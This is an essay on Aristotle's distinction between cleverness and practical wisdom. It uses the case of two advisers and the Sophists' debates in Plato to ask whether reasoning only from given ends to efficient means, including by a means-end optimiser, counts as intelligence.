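# Cleverness and practical wisdom: Aristotle's distinction and whether a means-end optimiser is intelligent

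## What is being asked, and which ideas does the question need?

Around 350 BC, the Greek philosopher Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Cleverness (*deinotes*) is the ability to reach whatever goal one has set. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) also requires that the goal be good. Philosophers still disagree about what this difference amounts to. Some hold that practical reasoning consists only of working out effective means, so a person with terrible aims and excellent plans makes no mistake in reasoning. Others think such a person reasons badly, or at least incompletely. The dispute also bears on the newer question of whether something that only finds efficient means to a given goal should be called intelligent.

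Suppose a man owns a bakery jointly with his sister and wants her out of it. He hires two advisers, Clara and Daniel, who work separately and propose the same lawful buyout, at the same price and with the same chance of success. Before she started, Clara asked him why he wanted the bakery to himself, and whether he would still be glad of it in ten years if his sister had stopped speaking to him. He had answers, and she went ahead. Daniel didn't ask. It never occurs to him, with any client, to question whether the aim is worth pursuing, so his silence wasn't due to tact or a view about what clients pay advisers for.

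Daniel's plan is as good as Clara's, so it gives no reason to think he lacks intelligence. Perhaps he lacks something else, such as kindness or experience of families. But Clara's question also took thought, and she could have done that thinking badly by asking about the wrong thing or believing a poor answer. If people can think well or badly about aims, then someone who never thinks about them seems to lack a mental ability, not only a pleasant trait. Perhaps, though, the only thing to get right about an aim is whether the client has it.

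### Ends, means and happiness

Much of the vocabulary for arguing about Clara and Daniel comes from Aristotle. He wrote two treatises on ethics, and most scholars think the *Nicomachean Ethics* is the later, improved one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Ethics*, nobody had written a treatise on ethics before him. He wanted his readers to live better, not just to know more.

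Aristotle begins with the thought that people do everything for the sake of some good. Doctors aim at health, shipbuilders at a ship, and generals at victory. An end is what someone aims at, and a means is what they do or use to achieve it. For the baker, sole ownership is the end and the buyout is the means. The same thing can be both an end and a means. Riding is the end for which a craftsman makes bridles, but for the cavalry it is a means of carrying out the general's strategy for victory.

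Aristotle argues that people must want at least one thing for itself. If they chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on forever and desire would be "empty and vain". This argument shows that each series stops, but not that they all stop at the same end. Aristotle allows for this, saying that if there are several final ends, the one to look for is the most final of them.

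Aristotle judges how final an end is by why people want it. They want wealth and flutes only for what they can do with them. They would want honour, pleasure and virtue even if nothing came of them, but they also want these things because they expect to become happy through them. Happiness is the only thing they never want for the sake of something else. In the modern debate, a "final end" is usually whatever an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else, even if it is silly or vile. If the baker wants his sister gone just so that she is gone, that is one of his final ends.

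"Happiness" is the usual translation of *eudaimonia*, but it is slightly misleading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Aristotle treats the word as a substitute for "living well", and neither expression merely describes a state of mind. Aristotle observes that nearly everyone agrees that living well is the highest good, but they disagree about what it is. Some say pleasure, others wealth or honour, and the same man may say health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor.

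Aristotle's own answer starts from what is peculiar to human beings. Plants also live, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves a life guided by reason. Living well as a human being then means doing well what reason makes possible. Happiness is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life, since one good day does not make a person happy. A reader may well ask why a thing's good should lie in what is peculiar to it, but the conclusion matters for Clara and Daniel. If happiness depends on how a whole life goes, a person can be wrong about whether he is achieving it and whether one of his aims belongs in it, so Clara's question to the baker would have a better and a worse answer.

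### Deliberation, choice and two kinds of virtue

Deliberation is thinking about what to do. Aristotle says people deliberate about things they can bring about by their own efforts, or with the help of friends, when they cannot be sure of the outcome. No sensible person, he says, deliberates about the diagonal of a square, the solstices, droughts, or the lucky discovery of treasure, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians.

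Deliberation works backwards from an end. A doctor who wants a healthy patient asks what would produce health, then what would produce that, until she reaches something she can do now. She then acts in the reverse order, starting with that step. Aristotle compares this to the way a geometer analyses a construction. The doctor tries the plan if every step looks possible, and gives it up if a step is impossible, for example because it needs money she cannot get.

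Choice is the result of deliberation. Aristotle defines it as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". People wish to be healthy, but they choose the exercise or diet that will make them so. They can wish never to die, or wish that a particular athlete would win, but they can't choose either. On his account, children and animals act voluntarily but don't choose, because they haven't deliberated.

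Aristotle's definition of choice requires both a desire and reasoning. "Intellect itself, however, moves nothing", he writes, so a thought about what leads to what produces action only if the person wants something. For the choice to be good, the reasoning must be true and the desire must be right. Someone who lends money to help a friend who will gamble it away has a decent desire, but is mistaken in believing that the loan will help. A forger who knows exactly how to copy a signature has the facts right but wants the wrong thing.

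The two halves match two kinds of virtue. The Greek word, *aretê*, means excellence in general and sounds less pious than "virtue". A virtue of character is a settled disposition to feel, want and choose well, which people form by habit. The standard example is courage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the courageous person judges that some dangers are worth facing and others are not, and feels fear accordingly, whereas the coward runs from every danger and the rash person from none. Aristotle illustrates the role of habit in *Book 2* by noting that throwing a stone upwards ten thousand times will not train it to rise, whereas people do become brave or cowardly through what they repeatedly do.

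A virtue of intellect is an excellence of thinking, such as skill in geometry, and it comes mostly from teaching. A person can have one of these virtues without having the others. Aristotle mentions Thales and Anaxagoras, two early philosophers who had theoretical wisdom but lacked practical wisdom. They knew things that were "remarkable, admirable, difficult, and divine" but didn't know what was to their own advantage.

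Aristotle classes practical wisdom as an intellectual virtue. It is excellence in practical thinking, which means deliberating well about living well as a whole, not just about particular goods such as health or strength. But he also holds that nobody can have it without good character. This makes Daniel hard to place. His failure to ask about the baker's aim might be one of intellect, of character, or, if Aristotle is right, of both.

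### Making and acting

Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from a similar excellence, *techne*, which translators render as "craft" or "art", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*. "Technical skill" is also close in meaning. A builder or a shoemaker has it. Aristotle defines it as a capacity to make things with true reasoning, so a person who throws stones together and happens to get a wall has no craft.

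Making has an end outside itself, as when a builder works for the sake of the house. In action, by contrast, "good action itself is its end". Keeping a promise to a friend, for example, is not for the sake of some product it leaves behind.

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from craft by looking at deliberate mistakes. A potter who spoils a pot on purpose, to show a pupil what too much water does, is a better potter than one who spoils it without meaning to. Justice works the other way, since a person who cheats a friend on purpose shows a worse grasp of how to treat friends than one who shortchanges him by accident. So practical wisdom cannot be a craft, which its owner can use or misuse at will. Aristotle adds that people can forget a merely reasoned skill but not practical wisdom, though he doesn't argue for this and it is less obvious.

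The contrast is less sharp than these examples suggest. Earlier in the same work Aristotle writes that "actions are for the sake of things other than themselves", which seems to contradict the claim that good action is its own end. A soldier who holds the line surely does it to save the city. One way to reconcile the passages is to say that he wants the city safe and also thinks that standing firm is right, whatever comes of it. Aristotle does say that a good person must do just acts "for the sake of the acts themselves". On this reading, making and acting are two ways of assessing what somebody does, more than two separate kinds of activity. For example, a surgeon's treatment of a patient can be assessed by whether it makes him healthy and by whether the surgeon deals with him honestly.

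One can assess Daniel's work in both ways too. His plan is a product, and one can check it for gaps, cost it and compare it with Clara's without knowing why the baker wants it. By that measure Daniel is a fine craftsman. But he has also performed an action, helping the baker push his sister out of a business, and one cannot tell from the quality of the plan whether that was a good thing to do.

### Means-end optimisers and value-free reasoning

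A means-end optimiser is a system with Daniel's skill at finding plans and none of his other traits. It selects the actions with the best expected score against a goal that it is given and does not assess.

A route-planning program is a simple means-end optimiser. Suppose two roads lead to the airport. The motorway takes thirty minutes on four days out of five and ninety minutes on the other, an average of forty-two. The back road always takes forty. If the goal is the shortest average journey, the program chooses the back road. If the goal is the best chance of arriving within thirty-five minutes, the same program with the same facts chooses the motorway, because it has a four-in-five chance of meeting that limit and the back road has none. The arithmetic is correct both times, but it does not show which goal is better or whether the traveller should fly at all.

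Philosophers call the human version instrumental reasoning, which means reasoning from a given end to the means that best achieve it. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Jonathan Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It is rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. Way explains that, on the traditional view, a person's ends are whatever she desires, and she is instrumentally rational insofar as she gets as much as possible of what she desires. Philosophers often take expected utility theory, which weighs outcomes by their probability, to be a way of working out that view, and the airport calculation is a simple example of the theory.

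Such reasoning is "value-free" in the sense that it doesn't involve judging whether the end is good. Way describes a man who decides to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife, though he knows he ought not to. Having decided, he still seems to be under some rational pressure to do what the affair requires, and if he never arranges a meeting, he is muddled as well as wrong. The smoker is under the same kind of pressure, though the two ends differ greatly in worth.

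The reasoning is still subject to standards, since beliefs about which road is quicker can be true or false, and can be combined well or badly. Its results can also still harm people or favour some over others.

It is also hard to keep other values out of a choice of means. Flying may be the best way to get from London to Paris, Way notes, but a slower route might be the rational choice if it lets you see some friends. A traveller can weigh this easily because she already cares about her friends. An optimiser whose only goal is to reach Paris as quickly as possible will choose the flight unless someone adds seeing friends to its goal.

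This gives two accounts of what Clara was doing when she questioned the baker. Perhaps she was reasoning about means. He presumably wants a sister to spend Christmas with as well as a bakery, and she was checking whether he would lose more of what he wants through the buyout than he gained. Or perhaps she was judging that shutting out one's sister for a larger share of a bakery is a poor way to live, whether or not he would come to mind it. The case as described fits either account. The accounts differ on whether such a judgement, which doesn't depend on anything he already wants, is reasoning at all.

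### Three questions that run together

The puzzle about Daniel is really three puzzles, and an answer to one of them can easily pass for an answer to the others.

One question is whether finding means to a given end is a mental ability. People can get what they want through luck, money or strong friends, and such success doesn't reflect an ability of mind. For Daniel's success to reflect one, it has to come from his grasp of what leads to what, and he should still be able to succeed when circumstances change, such as when he has a different client or his sister refuses to sell. This question is about how he works, and observation can largely answer it.

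Is instrumental reasoning the whole of practical reason? Watching Daniel can't settle this, because it is a question about standards. If a person's ends are bad, has he reasoned badly, or has he reasoned well but wanted bad things? Instrumentalism is the view that practical reason consists only of instrumental reasoning, so that no final end is irrational in itself. For an instrumentalist, Daniel's thinking about the bakery is missing nothing, provided that he took account of everything the baker wants. Way points out that, on this view, it would be rational to act morally only when doing so is a good means to one's ends, and that it seems easy enough to imagine cases in which it isn't.

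A further question is whether a means-end optimiser deserves to be called intelligent. The answer depends partly on how people use the English word, and they use it loosely, applying it to chess players, good doctors and dogs. Aristotle sorts good thinking into several excellences and doesn't ask which of them should have the general name, so his text alone can't settle the question. Somebody could stipulate a definition that suits the work in hand, but the word is also praise, and it raises expectations. A client who hears that his adviser is highly intelligent may assume that the adviser would have spoken up if the whole project were a mistake.

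An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone can consistently grant that Daniel has a real mental ability, deny that it is all there is to practical reason, and still call him intelligent, much as we can call a person musical who sings beautifully but cannot read a score. An instrumentalist could think that reason does not apply to final ends and still deny that the route-planning program is intelligent, on the grounds that it does not understand what a road is.

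People make mistakes when they treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. They might argue that Daniel reaches whatever goal a client gives him, so he is intelligent, so there can be nothing wrong with how he thinks. This argument starts from a fact about his ability and uses the word "intelligent" to reach a conclusion about the whole of his practical reason. It is equally tempting to argue that Daniel never considers what a plan is for, so he isn't really intelligent, so he can't be much good at getting people what they ask for. Whether or not he is intelligent, that conclusion is false, because the case stipulates that the baker can expect exactly as much from his plan as from Clara's.

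## Did the Sophists think that being rational means choosing effective means?

The Sophists taught something like Daniel's skill. They were professional teachers who toured the Greek cities from about the middle of the fifth century BC and charged for instruction in public speaking and in how to succeed in life. Many later readers have supposed that they taught effective means and didn't care about ends, which would make instrumentalism older than Aristotle. But this picture comes largely from Plato, their opponent.

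### Who the Sophists were

*Sophistes* comes from *sophia*, which means wisdom or expertise, and at first it meant any sage or expert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011), it later also covered the new travelling teachers, who met a demand for higher education in the richer cities and for training in persuasive speaking in the democratic ones. Speaking well also helped citizens defend themselves against lawsuits, which any of them might face. The best-known Sophists were Protagoras, Gorgias, Hippias, Prodicus and Thrasymachus. They had no organisation or shared doctrine, so it is risky to attribute a view to the Sophists as a group.

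Very little of the Sophists' writing survives. Much of our other evidence comes from Plato's dialogues, in which he puts arguments into the mouths of real people, often decades after the supposed conversation. Many Athenians thought Socrates was a Sophist, and Plato, who admired him, wanted to show that he was not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)* recounts the plot of the *Clouds*, a comedy of 423 BC in which Aristophanes makes Socrates the head of a school that teaches people to win bad cases. A debtor sends his son there. The son drives away the creditors, then beats his father and argues persuasively that he was right to do so. In 399 BC an Athenian jury condemned the real Socrates to death, partly out of hostility to Sophists.

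Plato therefore had a motive for making the contrast as sharp as possible. Wolfsdorf (2015), in *Sophistic Method and Practice*, argues that Plato took "sophist", a broad and respectable word, and narrowed it to mean foreigners who came to Athens, took money from naive rich boys and couldn't deliver what they promised. Poets, doctors and sculptors had travelled and taken fees for centuries without anyone thinking it shameful. When a Sophist offered to teach excellence (*aretê*), his customers could take this as a promise of wealth, influence and glory along with good character, but Plato treated it as a claim to moral knowledge, which he thought the Sophists lacked.

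Still, Plato didn't make all the Sophists fools or villains. His Protagoras is a dignified and fairly sympathetic figure, even though he gradually loses ground to Socrates. And two of the speakers whom people most often quote as typical Sophists may not have been Sophists. Plato never calls Thrasymachus one, and Callicles is an Athenian citizen who may never have existed.

### Protagoras and Gorgias

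Protagoras came closest to naming practical reasoning as his subject. In Plato's account he promises to teach a new pupil good deliberation (*euboulia*), meaning sound judgement in running a household and in contributing most effectively to the city's affairs. He doesn't mention good aims at this point, and an ambitious pupil might well take "effectively" to mean getting his own way. But when Socrates asks whether this is the art of running a city and making men good citizens, Protagoras agrees that it is. He goes on to argue, in a speech about the origins of civilisation, that no city can survive unless its people learn justice and self-restraint.

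That argument is itself about means, since it says that people who want to live in cities had better be just because justice keeps cities going. It gives everyone a reason to want justice in general, but leaves open whether one man might do better by cheating while his neighbours stay honest. Socrates asks Protagoras a similar question, whether a man who acts unjustly is being temperate, or sensible, in doing so. In W. R. M. Lamb's translation on Perseids, a website of classical texts, Protagoras replies that he would be "ashamed" to admit it, though many people say so. Plato, in *Protagoras*, then has him defend the popular view for the sake of argument. On this view, being sensible is thinking well, and an unjust man thinks well if he deliberates well about his injustice, provided that he prospers by it. Plato therefore knew of a view on which good deliberation could serve injustice, but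 he attributed it to the general public and showed the most famous of the Sophists declining to endorse it.

Protagoras also wrote that "man is the measure of all things", which Plato took to mean that whatever seems so to a person is so for that person. If this applies to aims, the baker who thinks sole ownership worth having cannot be mistaken about it, as an instrumentalist might say. But it would also apply to beliefs about means, so a traveller who thought the motorway quicker would be right, for him, even if it took longer. Someone who can't be wrong about what leads to what has no use for lessons in deliberation, so the doctrine is as much a problem for instrumental reasoning as for any other kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that Plato elsewhere has Protagoras say that experts can bring a city to better judgements, which seems to require facts about what is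 good for it. Nobody knows whether the inconsistency was Protagoras's or Plato's.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Gorgias boasts that he has often persuaded his brother's patients to take medicine or undergo surgery when his brother, a doctor, couldn't. He says that an orator would also beat a doctor if the two competed before an assembly for the post of city physician. He then defends his profession by comparing it to boxing. Someone who learns boxing has no right to hit his friends, he says, but if he beats up his parents, nobody should banish his teacher, who passed on the skill for use against enemies and wrongdoers. In Lamb's translation on Perseids, neither the teacher nor the art is "guilty or wicked", and Gorgias thinks the same is true of rhetoric.

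As Barney shows in *Gorgias' Defense* (2010), this speech contains two arguments, one from the comparison with boxing and one from the claim that the teacher supplies the skill for just use. She finds neither convincing. Boxers beat their parents so rarely that no teacher could expect it, whereas people misuse rhetoric often enough for Gorgias to defend himself before anyone has accused him. Gorgias also mentions nothing he does to keep his pupils honest. He says only that having the skill gives them no reason to misuse it, which is too weak an excuse. In the *Republic*, Socrates and his host agree that it would be wrong to return borrowed weapons to a friend who has gone mad. The weapons wouldn't give him a new reason to hurt anyone, but they would make it much easier. Barney adds that Gorgias had just advertised rhetoric as a way to enslave doctors and physical trainers.

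All this counts against the teacher's excuse, but Gorgias could be wrong about his own responsibility and still be right that the power to persuade is distinct from its use. His claim about the skill is also far from instrumentalism, which is a view about the whole of practical reason. He insists that an orator must use his power fairly and thinks one who doesn't deserves exile or death.

Socrates gets Gorgias into trouble in another way. He asks whether a pupil who didn't know what is just would learn it from Gorgias, and Gorgias supposes so. Socrates then argues that just as a man who has learnt building is a builder, a man who has learnt what is just is a just man, and a just man never wants to act unjustly. It follows that no orator whom Gorgias trained could misuse rhetoric, which contradicts what Gorgias has just said, that some do. Gorgias could easily have avoided the contradiction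 by denying that learning what is just makes a person just, since plenty of people know that they are cheating. His pupil Polus protests that Gorgias agreed to teach justice only because he was ashamed to refuse.

### Thrasymachus and Callicles

Thrasymachus praises injustice without shame. Early in the *Republic*, Socrates asks him whether justice is a virtue and injustice a vice. Thrasymachus says no, because injustice pays. He calls justice a noble sort of simplicity and injustice *euboulia*, or good deliberation, the word Protagoras used for what he taught. He thinks unjust people are intelligent and good, at least if they can be completely unjust and bring whole cities under their power. He doesn't have pickpockets in mind, though he thinks their crimes also pay if they aren't caught.

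Thrasymachus doesn't think that one aim is as rational as another, although his position sounds like efficiency without scruples. He is sure that a person should aim at his own advantage, and he thinks a just person is a kind of simpleton for giving some of it up. An instrumentalist couldn't say that, because by the instrumentalist's standard a man who wants to deal fairly with his neighbours more than he wants their money deliberates well when he pays his debts.

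In the *Gorgias*, Callicles says that a man who wants to live rightly should let his appetites grow as large as possible and have the courage and intelligence to satisfy them, whatever they are. His word for intelligence is *phronesis*, which Aristotle later reserved for practical wisdom. Of all the characters in Plato, Callicles comes closest to saying that intelligence is only for satisfying desires. But he also has opinions about which desires to have. When Socrates suggests that people who need nothing might be happy, Callicles replies that stones and corpses would then be the happiest of all. Later, after Socrates presses him with disreputable examples, he says that some pleasures are better than others. He also agrees with Socrates that it takes an expert to tell which pleasures are good. By then he has given up the idea that intelligence is only for satisfying whatever appetites a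 man has.

### Ober's case for a Greek discovery

The historian Josiah Ober has made the fullest modern case that the Greeks had a theory of instrumental reasoning and that the Sophists spread it. Everyone reasons from ends to means, but in *The Greeks and the Rational*, Ober (2022) argues that around the middle of the fifth century, people in Athens began to describe such reasoning in general terms and debate it. He calls the result a "folk theory" because it had no single author, and says that the Sophists promoted its expert use as a specialised skill.

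According to this theory, a rational person ranks the outcomes she might bring about and has consistent beliefs about the world. She chooses the best of the options she thinks are open to her, and acts on it. The theory doesn't require her ranking to be good.

Ober's main evidence is a sentence from the *Memorabilia*, recollections of Socrates by the Athenian soldier and writer Xenophon. Someone asks Socrates whether people who know what they ought to do, but do the opposite, are wise but lacking in self-control. He answers that they are unwise, and that everyone chooses, from what is available, "what they think is most advantageous to themselves", and does it.

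Ober reads this almost as a recipe that applies to everyone, not only philosophers. The verb for choosing suggests that people think beforehand. From what is possible, they choose what they believe will bring the greatest advantage, though their beliefs may be false, and then they act. For example, a merchant who would most like to sell his oil in Athens hears that storms have closed the route, so he sells it for less in the nearest port. Although he does worse than he hoped, he has chosen the best of the options he believed he had.

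Socrates is the speaker, which limits the sentence's value as evidence about the Sophists. Ober replies that Socrates was repeating a widely shared idea, and that André Laks and Glenn Most include the passage in their edition of the Sophists' fragments and call Socrates an idiosyncratic sophist. It is therefore reasonable to think that Sophists would have agreed, though the passage doesn't record any of them doing so. Ober also acknowledges a narrower reading, which he discussed with the philosopher Terence Irwin, that Socrates may be describing only what people do when they stop to deliberate.

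The word "advantageous" is harder to interpret. People sometimes want things that they think will do them no good, such as another drink or revenge at any price. Ober avoids this problem by counting the satisfaction of any desire, even a desire for somebody else's good, as an advantage to the person who has it. On that reading, the sentence matches modern rational choice theory, the mathematical study of how self-interested agents choose. Otherwise, Socrates is saying that people aim at their own benefit and can be mistaken about what it is. He seems to need this second meaning because he goes on to conclude that people who act wrongly are unwise, and if advantage were whatever satisfied them, a wrongdoer who was satisfied would have made no mistake.

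In the *Protagoras*, too, one of Plato's most calculating accounts of practical reason comes from Socrates, with the Sophists as his audience. He praises an "art of measurement" with which a person could compare the size and number of present and future pleasures and pains, and so choose correctly. Scholars disagree about whether he means it.

Ober writes that the Greek idea of practical reason always included reasoning about effective means but wasn't always limited to it. In a short summary of the book for his publisher, he says that the Sophists made their students expert in strategic reasoning "for good or ill", and that Plato and Aristotle then added that truly rational people also choose their desires rationally.

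Reviewers have mostly argued about Ober's method. He uses decision trees and the payoff tables of game theory to analyse episodes in Greek literature, including a story in Herodotus where seven Persian conspirators debate whether to have a democracy, an oligarchy or a monarchy. Four choose monarchy, and Darius becomes king. Ober suggests that Darius could have rigged the result by exploiting the voting procedure. Roochnik (2023), in *Ways of Studying Practical Reason*, doesn't see how the tables help explain the passage, and complains that a book on practical reason has comparatively little about Aristotle. Van Velthoven (2023), in *Review of Josiah Ober's The Greeks and the Rational*, finds the same analysis revealing, but objects that Ober reconstructs a single Greek way of talking about rationality and leaves little room for others. This objection is more serious here because the Sophists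 agreed on so little.

### Sophists who praised virtue

A more direct way to test the idea is to look at what survives of the Sophists' own writing on how to live. Wolfsdorf's *Civic and Anti-Civic Ethics* does this and finds that most of it recommends virtue. In a story by Prodicus, the young Heracles stands at a crossroads where Vice offers him an easy road and Virtue a hard one, and he takes the hard one. In a lost dialogue by Hippias, a young warrior asks old Nestor after the fall of Troy how to earn the best reputation, and Nestor recommends a long list of admirable customs. These works advised young citizens to succeed in public life by doing their city good and winning its respect.

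The most interesting text for this question is an anonymous work, usually dated to the late fifth century BC. It is called the *Anonymus Iamblichi* because the later philosopher Iamblichus copied out parts of it. The author treats wisdom, strength and eloquence as possessions, and holds that a man who uses them for good ends has virtue, while one who uses them for base ends is thoroughly bad. He thinks the way to have virtue completely is to benefit as many people as possible. So a writer whom scholars class with the Sophists distinguished an ability from its good use, and judged the ends, well before Aristotle wrote his *Ethics*. Unlike Aristotle, he thinks that a bad man can have wisdom too, and misuse it.

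Wolfsdorf found very little evidence that the Sophists recommended selfishness. The only surviving fragment in which the historical Thrasymachus mentions justice calls it the greatest of human goods. It may come from a manual on how to arouse pity, so he may not have meant it, but there is no independent evidence that he held the views Plato gave him. Antiphon is the best candidate for a Sophist who did recommend selfishness. In papyrus fragments of his book *On Truth*, he writes that a man benefits most from justice if he respects the laws when there are witnesses and follows nature when there are none. His reason is that laws often bring people more pain and less pleasure than they need to.

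Antiphon treats justice as a tool. But he too takes an end for granted, a life with more pleasure and less pain, and he criticises the laws for getting in its way. Only about a tenth of his work survives, and Wolfsdorf thinks Antiphon may have gone on to argue for better laws. If he did, his advice about witnesses was part of a criticism of bad laws.

This evidence counts against Plato's picture more than Ober's. Ober's account doesn't require the Sophists to have been selfish, because a man can reason just as strategically about how to earn his neighbours' respect. Prodicus has Virtue advertise the pleasures of following her, such as praise from one's elders. Wolfsdorf has a "hunch" that the public-spirited writers and the selfish ones tacitly agreed that value depends on what people desire, and differed only about what human beings are like. If he is right, they had the beginnings of an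 instrumentalist theory. But this is only a hunch, and it doesn't easily fit the anonymous author's talk of good and base ends.

The Sophists probably sold skill in choosing means without believing that practical reason consists of nothing else. No surviving text claims that final ends can never be irrational, and several of their authors plainly thought some ends better than others. The Sophists may never have considered the general question of whether practical reason involves more than choosing means. As Wolfsdorf points out, they were advising young male citizens of particular cities, who already knew roughly what success looked like.

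### Plato's replies

Even if no Sophist held the view that skilled injustice is good thinking, Plato thought it worth answering, and he tried several times.

In the *Republic*, Socrates first tries to show that injustice doesn't work. He asks Thrasymachus whether a city, an army or a gang of robbers could get anything done if its members kept cheating one another, and Thrasymachus admits that they couldn't. So even crime needs some justice when more than one person takes part. This is a good point about means, but being about means limits what it can show. The robbers have to share the loot fairly among themselves, but they can go on robbing everyone else. Socrates then says that a single unjust man will be at odds with himself, as the gang would be, but a disciplined villain needn't be divided.

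In Plato's *Gorgias*, Polus says that orators, like tyrants, can kill, rob or banish anyone they please. Socrates answers that they have hardly any power, because they do what seems best to them but almost nothing that they want. A patient who swallows foul medicine wants only to be healthy, and a merchant who risks a dangerous voyage wants only the money. Killing and banishing are likewise neither good nor bad in themselves, so a tyrant wants to do them only for the sake of some good that he expects. If he has a rival killed and his own life goes worse as a result, he has done what seemed best to him but not what he wanted. Since power is supposed to be good for the person who has it, the freedom to injure yourself by mistake isn't power.

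The problem is that "want" is ambiguous. Someone who picks up a glass of vinegar, thinking it is wine, does in a sense want that glass, since he reaches for it. In the same sense, the tyrant wanted his rival dead. Socrates also assumes that the tyrant's life went worse because of what he did. That was the point in dispute, and Socrates argues for it only later in the dialogue.

This argument is odder still as a reply to people who think only about means, because it criticises the tyrant for choosing bad means. Socrates assumes that everyone has the same final end, which is to do well, and that the tyrant has miscalculated how to get there. An instrumentalist could accept all of this about a tyrant who does want, above all, to do well. If a tyrant said that he would rather see his rival dead than be happy, Socrates could not use this argument against him. Socrates could make a similar argument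 to the baker, who might be buying out his sister for the sake of a contentment that the buyout will destroy, but it would again depend on what the baker wanted.

Plato addresses this question more directly in a later part of the *Republic*, on education. Socrates says that the other virtues of the soul come from habit and practice, but the power of thought never loses its strength and becomes useful or harmful depending on which way it faces. His example is clever rogues, whose petty souls keenly see whatever they are turned towards. Their eyesight is good but serves vice, so the more sharply they see, the more harm they do. If someone had cut away their attachment to food and similar pleasures in childhood, he says, the same people would have seen the truth just as sharply.

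Socrates' description of the rogue seems right as an account of what Aristotle would call cleverness, since a competent poisoner is more dangerous than a clumsy one. But it concedes a good deal to Gorgias, who said that the same power can be used well or badly. Socrates now says this about thought itself. He adds that the rogue is looking in the wrong direction, which would be a failure of understanding if there is something better to see. Plato believed there was. He called it the Form of the Good, a reality that makes all good things good and that a mind can come to know after long training. Someone who doesn't believe in the Form can admire the comparison with eyesight and still say that the rogue thinks perfectly well but lacks decent desires.

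Elsewhere Plato denies that such thinking is wisdom. In a funeral speech for Athenian soldiers in the *Menexenus*, the dead tell their sons that all knowledge separated from justice and the rest of virtue is plainly unscrupulousness (*panourgia*), not wisdom. Aristotle uses the same word for cleverness in the service of a bad goal. But the *Menexenus* passage gives no argument for its claim, and many scholars suspect that the speech is a parody. The claim also concerns only what to call an unscrupulous person's ability, and doesn't show that he is any less skilled.

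In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates raises a puzzle that is a bigger problem for his own view than for the Sophists'. He says that the expert in arithmetic is best at lying about it, since an ignorant man who tries to give a wrong answer may give the right one by accident. Similarly, a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can't help it, and Socrates makes the same point about wrestling, singing and archery. He then argues that if justice is a power of the soul, or a kind of knowledge, or both, the soul that does wrong on purpose is the better one, and the man who willingly acts unjustly, if there is such a man, must be the good man. Hippias says that he can't accept this conclusion. Socrates says that he can't either, and the dialogue ends soon afterwards.

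The phrase "if there is such a man" gives Plato one way out of the puzzle, since Socrates usually held that nobody does wrong willingly. But the puzzle also shows what was wrong with Socrates' refutation of Gorgias. Socrates had argued that a man who has learnt what is just is just, in the way that a man who has learnt building is a builder. A builder can put up a bad wall on purpose, however, and still be a builder. If knowing what is just resembles knowing how to build, a man could use that knowledge to cheat his friends. So either the comparison fails or Gorgias was right about misuse. Aristotle's remarks about deliberate mistakes suggest that he gave up the comparison.

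### Ability and purpose

Aristotle sided with Gorgias on the narrower question of whether the art of persuasion is neutral. In the *Rhetoric* he considers the complaint that someone who uses this power unjustly might do great harm. He answers that the same is true of every good thing except virtue, and especially of the most useful ones, such as strength, health, wealth and the ability to command an army. Barney thinks that this misses Plato's point, perhaps deliberately. Plato's main complaint in the *Gorgias* was about what rhetoric is, and would apply even if rhetoric never harmed anyone. Socrates calls it a knack for gratifying people without knowing what is good for them, and a form of flattery, like fancy cooking.

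A few lines later in the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that a man is a sophist because of his purpose, not his ability. His word for purpose is *prohairesis*, which he also uses for choice in the *Ethics*. The same art enables a person to recognise both what is persuasive and what only appears to be, just as someone trained in logical argument can tell a real proof from a sham one. In argument, a man who has the ability is called a "dialectician" and one who chooses to misuse it is called a "sophist", but in public speaking the honest man and the dishonest one are both called "rhetorician". In the *Metaphysics*, too, Aristotle distinguishes the sophist from the philosopher by the kind of life the sophist has chosen.

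## How does Aristotle separate cleverness from practical wisdom?

In the last two chapters of Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle claims that a person without good character can't have practical wisdom, because there is something that such a person doesn't see. Practical wisdom is therefore more than cleverness that happens to serve a good goal, even if the honest debater differs from the sophist only in purpose.

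### Is practical wisdom any use?

Aristotle begins with an objection that practical wisdom is useless. It is about what is just, noble and good for human beings, but a good person does those things anyway, and knowing about them doesn't seem to help. Similarly, a healthy man has a good colour because he is healthy, not because he has studied medicine. If practical wisdom is instead for becoming good, people who are already good don't need it, and the rest could obey someone who has it, as patients follow a doctor's orders without learning medicine.

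*Reason in Action in Aristotle*, a journal article on this chapter, traces the complaint to two meanings of "healthy". A good complexion is healthy because it comes from health, and exercise is healthy because it produces health. Practical wisdom could likewise be knowledge of what good people do or of what makes people good, and either way we seem able to do without it.

Aristotle replies that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing, because it is the excellence of a part of the soul. He then says that theoretical wisdom produces happiness by being part of a good condition, as health does, and not by bringing one about, as medicine does. He seems to mean this about practical wisdom too.

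His longer answer starts from the difference between doing just things and being just. People sometimes do what the law requires unwillingly, in ignorance, or for some ulterior reason, rather than for its own sake as a good person would. The article illustrates why this might matter with the example of someone in a bar who overhears Spanish and imitates it perfectly. She isn't speaking Spanish, because the sounds she makes don't express any knowledge of the language. Golf is different, since a beginner whose terrible swing happens to put the ball in the hole has still hit a hole-in-one. If acting justly is like speaking a language, someone who merely follows a wise friend's instructions isn't acting justly, even if they do the right things.

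*Reason in Action in Aristotle* acknowledges that the comparison doesn't prove justice is like Spanish rather than golf. Aristotle still has to show what the obedient person lacks, and here he brings in cleverness.

### What cleverness is

Aristotle says that good character makes a person's choice right, but carrying out that choice takes a different ability. Cleverness is the ability to do whatever leads to a goal we have set, and to achieve it. It deserves praise when the goal is noble, but is unscrupulousness (*panourgia*) when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing.

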